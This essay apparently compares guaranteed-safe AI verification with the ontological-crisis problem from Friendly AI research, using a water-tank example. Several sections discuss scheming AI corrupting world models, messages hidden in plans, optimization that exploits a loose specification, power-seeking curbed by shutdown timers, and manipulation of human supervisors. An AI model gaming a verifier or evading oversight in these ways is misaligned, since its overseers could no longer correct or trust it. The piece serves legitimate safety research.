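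Searching for bad examples is more promising. davidad's plan includes AI services that look for histories that satisfy the current requirements but that people would strongly disapprove of. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ. In the revised tank model, either search could turn up a tank that is 92 °C in its upper part and 60 °C in its lower part. A person who sees this case can tell at once that the rule needs changing, even if they missed the problem in the formula. The first kind of search could even catch the impurity once chemists have added it to the model, because a tank that bursts at 75 °C satisfies the old rule. Such a search is only as good as the judgment of whoever or whatever decides which cases people would disapprove of, and a large model contains far too many cases to show them all.

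### Proving it again

Dalrymple and colleagues expect verification to get easier over time, because once good specifications and methods exist, checking each new AI system against them should take little effort. Revising the world model is harder, because every system that shares the model may need a new certificate at once. Ammann wants the database to check changes incrementally, so that adding a fact doesn't require rechecking everything. Correcting a fact takes more work than adding one, because the tool also has to find every proof that used the old version.

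Even so, proofs are quickly getting easier to produce. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A version of 76,000 lines followed within the week, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Engineering proofs have their own difficulties, and Ammann thinks that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. The program's alternative is a *certificate*, a mathematical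 object that is hard to find but easy to check, and that AI could help find.

People don't have to read a proof of this size. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people can understand the checker instead, but they also have to understand the statement it confirms. For the Riemann hypothesis this was easy, because mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on what the statement was. For the tank, the discovery of layers makes it unclear what the statement should be. A prover can establish that the mean stays below 80 °C or that the maximum does, but which of the two the rule should limit isn't a mathematical question.

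Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as proof search improves, and wants a small human team to be able to audit the work of a much larger fleet of AI agents. Fast proofs could make that audit harder. If a new proof takes a minute but deciding on the rule takes three weeks, the decision is what keeps the household without hot water. The engineers will be under pressure to accept whichever version of the rule already has a proof.

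### Who approves the result?

In davidad's plan, the people affected receive reports on the proposed policy and on what would probably happen without it. They decide together whether to deploy it, for example by a weighted majority vote. Kolly and Segerie explain that if the policy later malfunctions, people can delete it and repeat the earlier steps. Kolly and Segerie see this as a remedy for bugs rather than for an AI system with the wrong aims. Deleting the policy also can't undo what it has already done.

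Revising the model can change what a rule means without a vote by the people who approved it. Suppose a household agreed to "T never exceeds 80 °C" when T was the temperature of all the water. If a revision makes T the mean temperature, the household has not agreed to the new limit. A sensible procedure would treat an edit to the model as an edit to every rule that uses the changed part, and send those rules back to the people who approved them. This would be slow, and most of the reviews would change nothing.

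Such reviews are quicker when engineers have written a *safety case*, as they do in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in its intended setting, with evidence for each step. For the tank, engineers might write that the limit exists to prevent scalding and that the thermometer shows the temperature of the hottest water, citing a factory test as evidence for the second claim. When someone discovers the layers, the engineers can look up which claims relied on well-mixed water. They can also use the stated purpose to choose between the mean and the maximum, which the formula "T ≤ 80" doesn't settle.

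Keeping such a document current is hard when the system keeps changing. Zou describes assurance as continuing throughout a system's life, from the first requirements to monitoring in use. But different activities often rely on different models, so the simulator, the monitor and the safety case may each define acceptable risk or the system's permitted operating conditions differently. Zou finds that consistency becomes harder to maintain as AI systems become more adaptive. In the tank example, the verifier might already use two temperatures while the monitor still uses one.

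The certificate needs a version number for the same reason. Ammann points out that anyone who receives a proof from another organization needs good reason to believe it's about the system in front of them. A proof about the one-temperature model is still valid after the revision, so a buyer who doesn't know the model has changed can't tell that the proof is out of date.

### Specifications that update themselves

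Two papers from 2026 propose leaving more of this work to AI. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, sets out a research agenda in which verification is continuous. The agent keeps estimating how far its world model is from reality and by what safety margin it still meets the specification. When that margin gets too small, the verifier can reject a policy change, request more data or trigger refinement of the model.

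Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot. After training mostly in the main corridor, it finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, although it has never seen the forklifts that drive there. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has more data. This addresses a weakness of one-off verification, because the guarantee would exclude areas where the model is based on little evidence.

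The agenda goes further when a corridor is blocked and part of the specification no longer applies. A language model then rewrites the specification, generates a new world model as a program and submits it to the verifier, which returns any counterexamples. Delgrange also suggests rewarding the language model in training when verification succeeds. That looks risky if the same model writes the specification, because a weaker specification is easier to satisfy. If the model had to repair the tank's rule, this training would favor choosing the mean over the maximum. The verifier can check a program against the new rule, but not whether that rule protects the same people as the old one.

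*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) uses evidence of harm instead. A language model plans its actions under a set of rules in plain English. After each step it is told only whether the step was dangerous, and after each round of three attempts it rewrites the rules. In one of the five small grid worlds, the quickest route pushes a box into a corner where it can't be retrieved. That route earns 45 points on the visible score but 35 on a hidden score that includes safety, while a detour earns 43 on both. The model learned to take the detour and wrote a rule that certain squares are dangerous to enter from the north.

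With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median number of danger signals in the final round was zero in all five worlds. When Gallego withheld the danger signals and let the model revise its rules using only the visible score, the results were sometimes worse than with no revision. In a boat race where the model's default behavior was already safe, the median hidden score with Claude fell from 20 to −10. So rewriting rules to improve performance can unintentionally make a system less safe.

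The danger signals came from the hidden score, so the experiment depended on a source that could already identify danger. Gallego accepts that this is an idealization but argues that noticing danger is easier than writing a rule about it. The tank example supports this, since a person who has never heard of layers can still report a scald, and a few reports would show that a limit on the mean is wrong. But the method needs some harm or near miss to learn from, which is too late if the first signal is a burst tank. Gallego also tested the effect of false alarms. When half of the harmless steps produced a warning, the hidden score fell by 15 percent on average and by 59 percent in the worst case. The test never removed real warnings, however, and missing warnings are the more likely problem when a specification has stopped tracking harm without anyone noticing.

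### What the British program has built

Safeguarded AI began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its original plan included £18 million for a team that would develop AI able to use the program's formal tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), davidad explained that the agency had stopped that part because general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain many of the necessary abilities without a dedicated team. ARIA put the money into the tools instead.

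The plan for the tools also changed. According to *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on the mathematics blog Azimuth, David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK was supposed to integrate the formalisms of many separate teams until davidad revised the plan. Davidad has since become the program's technical advisor.

Version control is still among the goals. ARIA's *Funded projects* assigns the theory teams to define data structures that support it, and in May 2026 Ammann described branching, merging and checking proofs on every change as requirements for the tools. Some components exist. HASH, a start-up whose CEO and CTO lead one of the program's teams, has released a database engine that can track several timelines, such as when a fact was true and when someone recorded it. The company says on its page about Ammann's program that its software closely matches these requirements. CatColab,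 a shared modeling tool that Ammann cites, became able to combine Petri nets (diagrams of how things move between states) in March 2026, as Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.5* (2026) reports. These components help people store and combine models, but a new model's authors must still decide what an old rule should mean in it.

The applications have moved away from systems like the tank. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for AI that controls physical equipment in favor of cybersecurity, where the need is most urgent according to the page for Ammann's program. World models for software can also need revision, even though a program's text is a complete description of what it should do. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Engineers who learn of such an attack have to add the hardware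 to their world model and then decide again what "secure" should mean in it.

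## Is this the same problem that Friendly AI research faced?

Nobody seems to have explicitly compared the two problems, so the comparison is an inference from two separate literatures. The closest is davidad's 2022 remark about rebasing preferences when the causal model changes, which doesn't mention ontological crises. In a footnote to the same post, davidad separates the two projects, deferring "ambitious" alignment, in which an AI would pursue what is really valuable, and proposing a stop-gap system to prevent catastrophe in the meantime.

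The two look identical as problems about meaning. They differ in how much harm an unsolved case is likely to do, but the difference is smaller than one might expect.

### The shared structure

The rule for the storage tank is a simple utility function g(T), which is 1 if T is at most 80 and 0 otherwise. De Blanc's agent has a utility function that maps old states to real numbers, and g maps old states to 0 or 1. When a revision changes the states, both functions need a translation map, and neither gives a reason to choose one candidate map over another. This is true whether an agent maximizes the function's value or a verifier checks it.

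Specifications often apply to whole histories rather than single states. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), davidad recommends scoring the full course of events, including the system's actions, because otherwise the ends may always justify the means. But a history is a sequence of states and actions, so if revising the world model leaves the old states undefined, a rule about histories becomes undefined too.

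### Who changes the model?

De Blanc describes an agent that upgrades or replaces its own ontology. In guaranteed-safe AI, people are supposed to do this. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) opposes fully automated world modeling because a mistaken or scheming AI could introduce errors. Instead, narrow AI assistants would suggest edits and human experts would audit them. This is an advantage because an engineer who adds layers to the tank's model can find out that the limit was there to prevent scalds, whereas de Blanc's program receives only two sets of matrices.

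An agent can face an ontological crisis even when someone else changes its ontology, so outside revision doesn't separate the two problems. De Blanc introduces the quantum example with "If we replace our agent's ontology", and the change-collecting robot got its new physics from a prankster, yet both agents have a crisis. It helps if someone who knows the goal's purpose takes part in translating it into the new ontology, but the older agents could have had such help too.

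Some current research is also moving the work back to the machine. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) describes a robot planner that uses a vision-language model to give objects tags such as "metal", then matches the tags to classes in a formal safety ontology. The paper warns that the manual effort could become a bottleneck if the system must cover thousands of safety documents. For long-term use where new objects, preferences and contexts keep appearing, it suggests a mechanism for developing the ontology through learning. Delgrange, whose agents would write their own abstractions and specifications, warns that drift in either can amplify errors.

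Keeping people informed about such changes is itself an unsolved problem. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a self-revising system should keep its old abilities, absorb new evidence quickly and let people trace every update to its evidence. The survey finds that no current system meets all three requirements. A developer who gives up traceability for faster updates builds a system similar to de Blanc's agent.

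### Stopping the system to make repairs

Friendly AI researchers worried about an agent that would resist correction. davidad's list proposes a shutdown timer instead of a shutdown button. The system has less reason to gather power if it can only benefit from that power before the timer runs out, and people can revise the model between runs. Being able to revise it then is probably the most important difference between the two problems, because an agent in an ontological crisis has to translate its own goal before it can continue, while the tank's engineers can leave the heater off until they decide what to change.

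According to the list, the timer lets people change course only if the specification is good enough to keep most of them "physically and mentally intact". So people can repair the specification later only if it has protected them until then. This condition hardly matters for a water heater, because a scald leaves plenty of people able to fix the rule. But if a system could injure or manipulate a large part of the population, its first failure might leave too few people able to correct it.

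The timer may also be long. In 2022 davidad suggested that the top-level policy might run for "some number of decades", to allow time for more ambitious alignment work. Most sciences would change at least one model that matters to people's safety in that time.

Stopping can itself be dangerous. Ammann considers electrical grids and supply chains good uses for guaranteed-safe AI, and a city can't go without electricity while engineers revise a definition. The same problem arises if the system defends people against other AI systems. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), davidad no longer expects the world to coordinate on using AI safely, and now hopes that aligned AI systems will use formal tools to prove things to each other and form a coalition against rogue ones. Taking a defender offline for three weeks would give attackers an opening. AI systems would presumably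 also exchange many of the proofs among themselves, so fewer people would be able to notice that a term had changed its meaning.

Ammann describes the *black-box simplex architecture*, which doesn't require a full stop. An advanced controller runs the system, and a simpler baseline controller stands by. The verifier only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the baseline could still bring the system back to safety, rather than prove that the advanced controller is always safe. If the baseline is about to lose that ability, it takes over.

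This makes the proof much shorter, but "could still bring the system back" describes a set of states in the world model. If the tank's rule limits the mean temperature, a tank that is 92 °C at the top and 60 °C at the bottom counts as safe, and the baseline never takes over.

### Goals with an upper limit

An agent told to make diamond can always do better by making more, whereas a tank at 60 °C already satisfies the 80 °C rule completely. davidad's list takes the idea further by adding a score that either has upper and lower limits or is yes or no, and a cap on the probability of success that the system gets credit for, at 98 percent for example. Without the cap, even a modest task would reward a system for gaining power, since in an uncertain world more power can always raise the chance of success a little.

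Another advantage of prohibitions is that when their meaning is in doubt, a system can often satisfy every reading by doing less. In tests with a small language model, the planner from *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* took no hazardous actions but also never produced a successful plan. That is a poor result for a household robot, but a good fallback when a safety rule has just become ambiguous.

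But bounded goals can have ontological crises too. De Blanc's examples were holding a region at a set temperature and standing at the right-hand end of a corridor, with a score of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Limiting the score reduces how hard the agent pursues the goal but doesn't settle what the goal refers to.

Pressure on the safety specification may also come from the system's task. Ammann would put the task into a separate specification, so that the verifier faces a *reach-avoid problem*, in which the system must reach a goal without entering forbidden states. If the goal is the lowest possible heating bill, the system will go as close to the forbidden states as the savings justify. Unlike the prohibition, the search for savings has no limit, and it can lead the system into any state that the prohibition's wording mistakenly allows. davidad would limit the task as well, to things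 like supplying clean water, which would help if customers accepted a system that stops at good enough.

A yes-or-no score can also depend on a very difficult concept. A commenter on davidad's list suggested that AI-generated persuasion could leave people effectively insane, and asked how anyone could check for this without first specifying human values. davidad replied that the superintelligent system would only argue that a policy meets the specification, and that the world model should stay largely agnostic about human behavior, so the system couldn't use it to plan propaganda. The commenter still didn't see how such a system could avoid influencing people while it carried out its task. If "catastrophe" includes damage to people's judgment, then specifying "no catastrophe" requires part of a theory of human values.

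### Narrow uses

Ammann wants guaranteed-safe AI to be used not for chatbots but in fields that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate. The proposal also covers only AI systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, which excludes the agent that works its way from classical to quantum physics. This limit seems sensible for an engineering method, but it doesn't solve the older problem for systems above it. Even with systems below the limit, people can still make new discoveries, such as that water forms layers.

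In the comments on Ammann's post, a critic who had attended the workshop where researchers drafted the 2024 paper objected that advocates shift their case. They talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, and about rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when arguing that it is important. Another commenter asked how much economically valuable work would qualify if AI could only do tasks with formally verified, unique solutions. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, davidad estimated that the share could eventually be 5 to 12 percent of GDP. That would be an enormous achievement for a safety method, but it would leave most of the economy to systems without such guarantees. The narrowness of guaranteed-safe AI is therefore a good reply to the comparison with Friendly AI research only within that share.

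### A gap that exists before any revision

De Blanc's crisis occurs when the agent adopts a new ontology. In guaranteed-safe AI, there are two ontologies from the start, because the world model has one and the AI system that proposes actions may have a richer one in its weights. Suppose the system has learned from the records of thousands of tanks and represents layers internally, while the engineers' model has only the mean temperature. The system could propose heating only the top half to 92 °C, and the plan would pass verification. The rule already fails to cover a distinction that the system can use, even though the engineers haven't revised anything.

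This resembles the problem of finding "diamond" inside an unreadable program, and davidad lists research on gaps between human and machine ontologies as relevant to the plan. The plan avoids the hardest part of the problem because nobody has to locate temperature in the AI's weights to write the rule. People check the world model and the specification, which davidad expects to be far simpler than the plans an AI would produce. The drawback is that people may not learn what their own model lacks, even when the AI system represents it.

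The AI system needs no bad intentions for this to cause harm. Wang and colleagues point out that optimization can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, and a simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose one in 10,000 of the heating schedules that pass the check would overheat the top layer. Someone who picks a passing schedule at random runs a risk of 0.01 percent. Now suppose the overheating schedules are also the cheapest, since they heat only half of the water, and a program picks the cheapest of 100,000 passing schedules. The chance that at least one of them overheats the top layer is

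1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995,

so the program almost certainly picks a dangerous one. A commenter on davidad's 2022 post called this kind of search "adversarial pressure on your theorem".

Ammann's defense against a devious AI is to demand a proof that its solution is the only one that meets the requirements. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it can influence the world through at most one bit. This should work against messages hidden in a plan, but it doesn't help with the tank. If the requirements are a mean temperature of at most 80 °C and the lowest cost, the only solution may well be the schedule that scalds someone, and even an honest AI would have to propose it.

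The two problems seem most alike in that both can lead a system to satisfy a goal whose terms no longer match what its designers meant. In the Friendly AI problem, a single agent searched for ways to satisfy the goal, while guaranteed-safe AI uses one program to search and another to check.

### Does every safety strategy have this weakness?

In response to doubts about world models, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, any of which could be wrong. Ammann repeats this argument and says it isn't clear that guaranteed-safe AI, whose assumptions are at least explicit, needs more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than other strategies.

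Safety engineers have reached a similar view independently. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, start from the premise that all interactive systems need a model of their world to calculate effective behavior. In self-driving cars and many other applications, a learned perception system builds that model. They outline a cautious view that nobody can assure the model's accuracy. A developer who skips the formal world model therefore still depends on a model, usually one that is harder to inspect.

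The reply is convincing about assumptions that are simply false. A measurement can refute the claim that "the heater adds at most 2 degrees a minute", and correcting it doesn't change what the rule means. A term that loses its meaning is a different problem, as one of Ammann's examples helps show. Ammann explains that a good world model can state that a temperature will be less than 50 without predicting its exact value. This works when only the value is uncertain. But if the water has layers, "the temperature is less than 50" may be true of the mean temperature and false at the top. A large enough margin would make it true of both, but nobody can work out how large without knowing about the layers.

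The lost term can fairly be counted as another false assumption, since anyone who writes T assumes that the tank has exactly one temperature, and a careful engineer might write that assumption down. But correcting it doesn't finish the repair. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a researcher who works on guaranteed-safe AI wrote that the guarantees confine errors to two places, the gap between the model and the world and the gap between the specification and the world. Adding layers to the tank model closes the first gap but exposes the second, because the model is now right and the rule doesn't specify what it limits.

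So the reply shows that rival strategies can also fail when the world turns out to be different, but not that they all fail in this way. An inspector with written instructions to keep "the temperature" below 80 °C has the same difficulty as the verifier, but an inspector who tests the water at the tap and reports whether it would scald someone avoids it.

### Would human judgment adapt better?

In the comments on the 2022 post, davidad addressed why anyone needs a formal specification when people could judge outcomes directly, given that people don't carry formal definitions of what they want and are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long. davidad answered that informal judgment is also buggy, since it varies between people, within one person, and between descriptions of what should be the same situation. davidad added that laws, which draw increasingly formal lines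 around definitely bad things, seem to have greatly reduced them.

Laws are an awkward example for this purpose because judges interpret them. When somebody invents a new kind of vehicle, a court can consider what an old traffic rule was for and decide whether it covers the vehicle. Nobody interprets "T ≤ 80" this way while the system is running. On the narrow question of adapting to layers, informal judgment clearly does better.

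It can also adapt in the wrong direction without anyone noticing. LessWrong's wiki page on ontological crises warns that changes in an AI's ontology may go undetected until something goes wrong. The same could happen to people, since someone whose concepts have shifted will judge the shift by the new concepts and tend to approve of it. A written specification at least preserves what people agreed to, so a later reader can see that it no longer fits.

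Judgment is also open to manipulation. In his list, davidad assumes that a superintelligent system could fool human supervisors, so he never makes their approval the target of the search. People would review simulated outcomes solely to identify safety properties missing from the specification. It seems right to rely on formal rules while a powerful system is searching, and on informal judgment between runs to decide what the rules should now mean. This works only if someone notices that the rules may need reinterpreting.

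### Can a goal avoid depending on a model?

Orthogonal, an organization for theoretical alignment research, has a more radical response to the same danger. It rejects goals that point to things inside an AI's model, because "ontology breaks" can destroy the reference and because such goals may not survive the AI's self-improvement. It wants a goal made entirely of mathematics, with no human concepts left for the AI to interpret. A hypothetical oracle with unlimited computing power would act well if given this formula, and the remaining task would be to build a real AI that follows it well enough.

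The tank example shows that formality alone can't provide this protection. "T ≤ 80" is pure mathematics, but it still failed because T gets its meaning from a model that people revised. Orthogonal's goal would have to avoid depending on any such model. A specification for a sorting program avoids this, but it is hard to see how a rule about hot water could.

A participant in an online discussion of alignment took the opposite view, arguing that a learning agent has to update its goal's references anyway. The utility function refers to concepts in the world model, so it needs updating whenever the model improves, and the better concepts can also improve the function. The agent's learned habits also become outdated when the model changes and need updating, which human brains evidently manage. On this view, an ontological crisis occurs when the agent stops making these routine updates.

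The participant conceded that the maintenance isn't automatic. The agent needs a reliable way to find its goal's concepts in the new model, and the participant regarded this as the core alignment problem for systems that learn. Guaranteed-safe AI gives that job to people, which can work only while revisions come slowly enough for them to keep up.
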